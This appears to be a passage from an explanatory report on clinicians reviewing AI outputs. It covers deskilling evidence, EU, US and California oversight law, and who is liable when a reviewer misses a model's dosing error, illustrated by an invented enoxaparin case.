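A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over the years if she rarely works without AI. The *JAMA* article cites evidence from colonoscopy, where doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen.

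The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

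The study can't show that using AI caused the decline, because it only compared two periods. Critics noted that the centres became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it in the first period. Such software usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have changed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practised for years.

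A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it on similar patients. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish how working with AI affects skills over time. Spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from noticing that a diagnosis doesn't fit, so the colonoscopy figures don't show how quickly clinicians who review language model outputs would lose their skills.

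Even so, a modest loss of skill could make useful review harmful. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 25%, while she still spoils 3% of correct outputs. The break-even error rate for the model rises from 5.7% to 10.7%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, her review used to lower the error rate to 7.7% but now raises it to 10.2%. If the model also improves in the meantime, her review adds even more errors on balance.

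New doctors may be at greater risk than experienced ones, because a trainee who always sees the AI's answer first may never acquire the diagnostic skill that an experienced physician built by diagnosing thousands of patients alone. In ten years, hospitals could be relying on that trainee to catch errors she never learned to recognise.

Hospitals could have doctors practice without AI on past cases with a confirmed diagnosis. This would be safer than having them handle current patients without it, because those patients would get worse care if the AI is much more accurate. The hospital could also use the past cases to measure how often each reviewer catches AI errors and how often they make harmful edits.

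## What does the law require, and who answers for a missed error?

A hospital that measures its reviewers' catch rates and harmful edits does more than the law generally requires. Most rules on clinical AI require a qualified person who can check an output, but they don't set a minimum catch rate. They also differ on who is responsible when the check fails.

An invented case shows the differences. A 74-year-old man weighing 80 kg is in hospital with a blood clot in his leg. The hospital requires its doctors to use a language model that drafts drug orders. The model's draft is for 80 mg of the anti-clotting drug enoxaparin twice a day, with the reason "standard dose for weight, kidney function adequate". His kidney function was adequate three months ago, but yesterday's test showed that his kidneys are failing, which would usually reduce the dose to 80 mg once a day. The doctor approves the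 order without opening yesterday's result. Two days later, the man has a serious bleed.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and help them stay aware of automation bias.

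Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) conclude that hospitals need to start training staff well before the duty becomes enforceable, because a clinician can't override a system whose weaknesses she doesn't understand.

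Neither article requires a clinician to approve every output. A hospital could plausibly audit a sample of low-risk outputs and review every enoxaparin order before release. For those orders, a provider that took Article 14 seriously would show the doctor which kidney result the model used and when the laboratory reported it.

The hospital would have to let the clinician change the dose, and arguably give her time to check it. The Act doesn't specify how much time counts as "necessary support", but a hospital that allowed ten seconds per order would struggle to argue that it had provided any. Making clinicians aware of automation bias is a weaker protection, since training did not reliably protect the physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial.

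### Which systems count, and from when

Most high-risk clinical systems are classed that way because of medical device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. EU law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions, so the enoxaparin tool would almost certainly be high-risk. The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, such as triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare.

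Dennstädt and colleagues place a chatbot that gives general health information in the limited-risk category, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Appointment scheduling is minimal-risk. A scribe that only turns speech into a note usually isn't a medical device, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to it, even though a wrong drug name in a note can hurt someone. If the vendor added a feature that suggests diagnoses, the scribe could become a high-risk system.

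Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, but in the original Act that date applied only to the directly listed uses, and AI in medical devices had until August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On either timetable, the oversight duties don't yet apply to the enoxaparin tool in December 2026. The European Commission has also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the duties could change again before they take effect.

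Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. To be compensated, the man who bled would need to bring a separate claim.

### The American test of independent review

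In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can decide whether the software needs the FDA's attention at all. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
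- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how it applies these conditions. For the fourth condition, it recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and point out missing patient data. Software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the clinician wouldn't have time to review it. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This change could cover many dosing tools.

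The fourth condition is difficult to apply to a language model because the reason the model gives may not be what led to its recommendation. Ashoo notes that the model generates its explanation the same way it generates the answer, so a physician may be reviewing a plausible account instead of a record of how the model reached that answer. For example, the enoxaparin model might write "kidney function adequate" because that phrase often follows a standard dose, without using any kidney result.

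The condition is more workable if the basis of a recommendation means the facts and evidence that would justify it, whatever actually produced it. Doctors can check whether a colleague's recommendation is sound without seeing how the colleague's brain produced it. Requiring them to see how a model arrived at a dose would be too strict, since nobody can fully do that and arguably no language model would meet the condition.

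On that reading, what the screen shows matters a great deal. "Kidney function adequate" alone gives the doctor a conclusion without the data she needs to check it. If the screen shows the kidney result, its date and the dosing rule for failing kidneys, she can see that the result is three months old, look for a newer one and catch the error, even if the model's account of its own reasoning is false.

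This works less well when a recommendation combines many sources. Ashoo separates three checks: whether each source exists and contains the claim, whether the model interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits the patient. The first check is quick, but the last may require the doctor to redo most of the work. For example, a model can accurately cite five real studies and still draw the wrong conclusion for a patient whom all five would have excluded.

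Developers can test some explanations in ways a busy doctor can't. They could give the model the same patient twice, once with healthy kidneys and once with failing ones. If the dose stays the same but the explanation mentions the kidneys, the explanation is misleading. The legal test does not specifically require this experiment, but it would be sensible for a hospital to request it before buying the tool.

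The exemption also depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians check its output, not on how often they catch its errors. A tool could therefore be exempt from FDA review because doctors are able to check it, then be used in a hospital where they have no time to do so. The American Medical Association has called for explainability in decision support tools, which would help doctors check the output but would not give them more time to do it.

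Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Even a stricter framework would cover only software that meets the definition of a device, which leaves out much of the AI that hospitals use.

### State laws that depend on a reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software also may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients.

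The restriction targets wrong denials, which are more harmful than wrong approvals because they can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The law is also fairly specific about what the reviewer must consider, so an insurer whose doctor signed denials without opening the files would be breaking it. But it sets no minimum time per case, and a doctor who sees the software's proposed denial first may accept it without further thought.

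Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the American Medical Association opposes replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI in coverage decisions.

California's AB 3030, which took effect on the same day, covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information. Unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, the clinic must tell the patient that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills.

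The exemption has a reasonable purpose. When a doctor has read a draft carefully and agrees with it, the message is hers in much the same way as a letter typed by an assistant. Patients who saw an AI label on every message might also stop noticing it. But a clinic can remove the label with a very quick review that looks the same from outside as a careful one. Suppose it sends 1,000 drafted replies, with the earlier assumption of 90 seconds for a thorough check:

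| What the clinician does | Clinician time | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every reply thoroughly | 25 hours | No AI label |
| Approves each after a five-second glance | About 1.4 hours | No AI label |
| Reads none of them | None | An AI label and a way to reach a human |

The middle row is arguably the worst for the patient, who gets neither a proper check nor a warning. A five-second glance at a long reply doesn't really meet the requirement to read and review it, but an inspector would need the clinic's logs to prove that. Clinics therefore have a reason to review just enough to drop the warning. Some will check carefully anyway, because they worry about their patients or about lawsuits.

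California could weaken this incentive by requiring the contact instructions on every AI-drafted message, even if it has been reviewed. It could also require evidence of review before the exemption applies, as in the draft Utah law, which would not count a review if the reviewer's workload prevented proper judgement.

Neither Californian law would have covered the enoxaparin order, because it was not an insurer's decision or a message to a patient. Texas regulates diagnosis more directly, requiring practitioners who use AI for it to review the records the AI creates. Utah, by contrast, has waived its requirements for some prescriptions, over its medical board's objections.

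### The physician answers for harm

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024, it recommended holding physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI. Ashoo points out that the same policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they must still interpret the output and justify their decisions.

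The federation considers it a violation of professional duties to accept an AI's output without human judgement, according to Law360. A doctor must also be able to explain why she rejected a recommendation, especially if the patient then comes to harm. She therefore can't protect herself by always following the model or always ignoring it.

Under this position, the doctor is responsible for the enoxaparin error. A medical board would probably ask why she approved a full dose without checking yesterday's kidney test. The question is fair because the result was available, and she would have been expected to check it if a junior colleague had proposed the same dose. The rule is also simple for patients, who know which person must explain what happened.

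However, the federation's policy is only guidance. Each state board decides whether to discipline a doctor, and a court hearing a malpractice claim decides separately whether the doctor was as careful as a reasonable doctor would have been. A court that blames the doctor may also blame the hospital or the developer.

### When the blame stops at the doctor

Critics say such rules turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who take the blame for systems they can't inspect. The doctor in this case didn't choose the tool, can't find out why it used an old result and can't repair it. If she is the only one held liable, the developer and the hospital have less reason to fix the problem, and another doctor may approve the same mistake.

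Contracts can shift blame to the clinician. A commentary on KevinMD (2026), a website for clinicians' opinion pieces, objects to vendor terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It argues that broad disclaimers were tolerable for appointment software but not for a product that writes suicide risk assessments.

Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If the enoxaparin tool's contract had a similar term, its developer would probably try the same defence. But a single ruling on one contract doesn't settle how other courts would treat a language model.

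Other courts have let patients pursue the companies behind the software. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) summarises a review of 51 cases involving software with a human in the loop. In one, *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court accepted as viable a claim that the defective interface of drug-management software had misled physicians. A viable claim may still fail, but the ruling means that a doctor's involvement doesn't automatically end the case against the developer. Patients can also sue hospitals over how they selected, maintained or updated a system.

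*Lowe v. Cerner* closely parallels the enoxaparin error if the screen presented the old kidney result as current. The man could then argue that the display caused the doctor's mistake. His argument would be weaker if the screen showed yesterday's result in red next to the proposed dose.

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The developer owes the patient the same amount even if a third party, such as a doctor, also made a mistake. It can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, so a term like the one in Alabama would not protect it from the patient's claim.

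### How the American Medical Association would divide responsibility

In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a liability framework that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to stop AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

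The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In such a clause, one party agrees to cover another's losses. If the man won his case against the enoxaparin tool's developer, a hospital that had agreed to indemnify the developer would have to pay.

Bettelheim lists the specific demands for legislation that the association added in November. Developers would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require clinicians to use a particular product. Physicians would be protected from liability if they used a product as intended and it injured a patient.

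The federation's and the association's positions differ most when the cause of the error was outside the doctor's control. Neither has ruled on a case like this one, so the table applies their general principles to three versions of it:

| What led to the wrong dose | Federation of State Medical Boards | American Medical Association |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's result was on the screen and the doctor didn't read it | The doctor answers | The doctor probably answers |
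| The software presented the old result as current | The doctor answers for relying on it | Mainly the developer |
| The hospital required the tool but hadn't connected it to the laboratory | The doctor answers for relying on it | Mainly the hospital |

The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in moving liability to others. But there is also a good practical argument for its approach, which is that whoever can best prevent an error should have a strong reason to do so. Suppose doctors approve 50,000 of these orders a year and need 30 seconds each time to look up the latest kidney test. That takes about 417 hours, or $50,000 at the earlier assumed rate, and some doctors will still forget. The developer could change the screen once so that it shows every doctor the latest result and its date.

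Responsibility for monitoring is less settled. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because the systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If the laboratory connection failed and each side expected the other to notice, the doctor approving the order would again be the last safeguard.

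### What a shield would do to review

If the law shielded the doctor from all liability for a dose that the model proposed, she would have one less reason to open the kidney result. The association's condition that physicians use a product as intended is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends largely on who defines the intended use.

A developer could write that doctors must "independently verify all relevant patient information" before approving an order. Almost no doctor with 40 orders to sign could do that fully, so the liability shield would cover almost no injuries. A fairer condition would name a few checks the doctor can realistically make, such as confirming the latest kidney result and the patient's weight. The hospital would then be responsible for giving her time to make them, and the developer for errors those checks couldn't reveal.

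The case for developer liability is even stronger when no clinician reviews the individual output. The AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component* describes IDx, which made the first software the FDA cleared to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. AMA policy is that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and IDx takes the same position. Under that policy, a company that wants to remove the reviewing doctor would have to pay for errors the doctor might have caught.

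Doctors could also become liable for not using AI. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established, accessible and well integrated into care that professionals can reasonably be expected to use it. Suppose the hospital also had a proven dose checker that would have flagged the patient's failing kidneys, but the doctor had switched it off because it raised many false alarms. Her lawyer would have to explain why she switched off the checker but trusted the other software.
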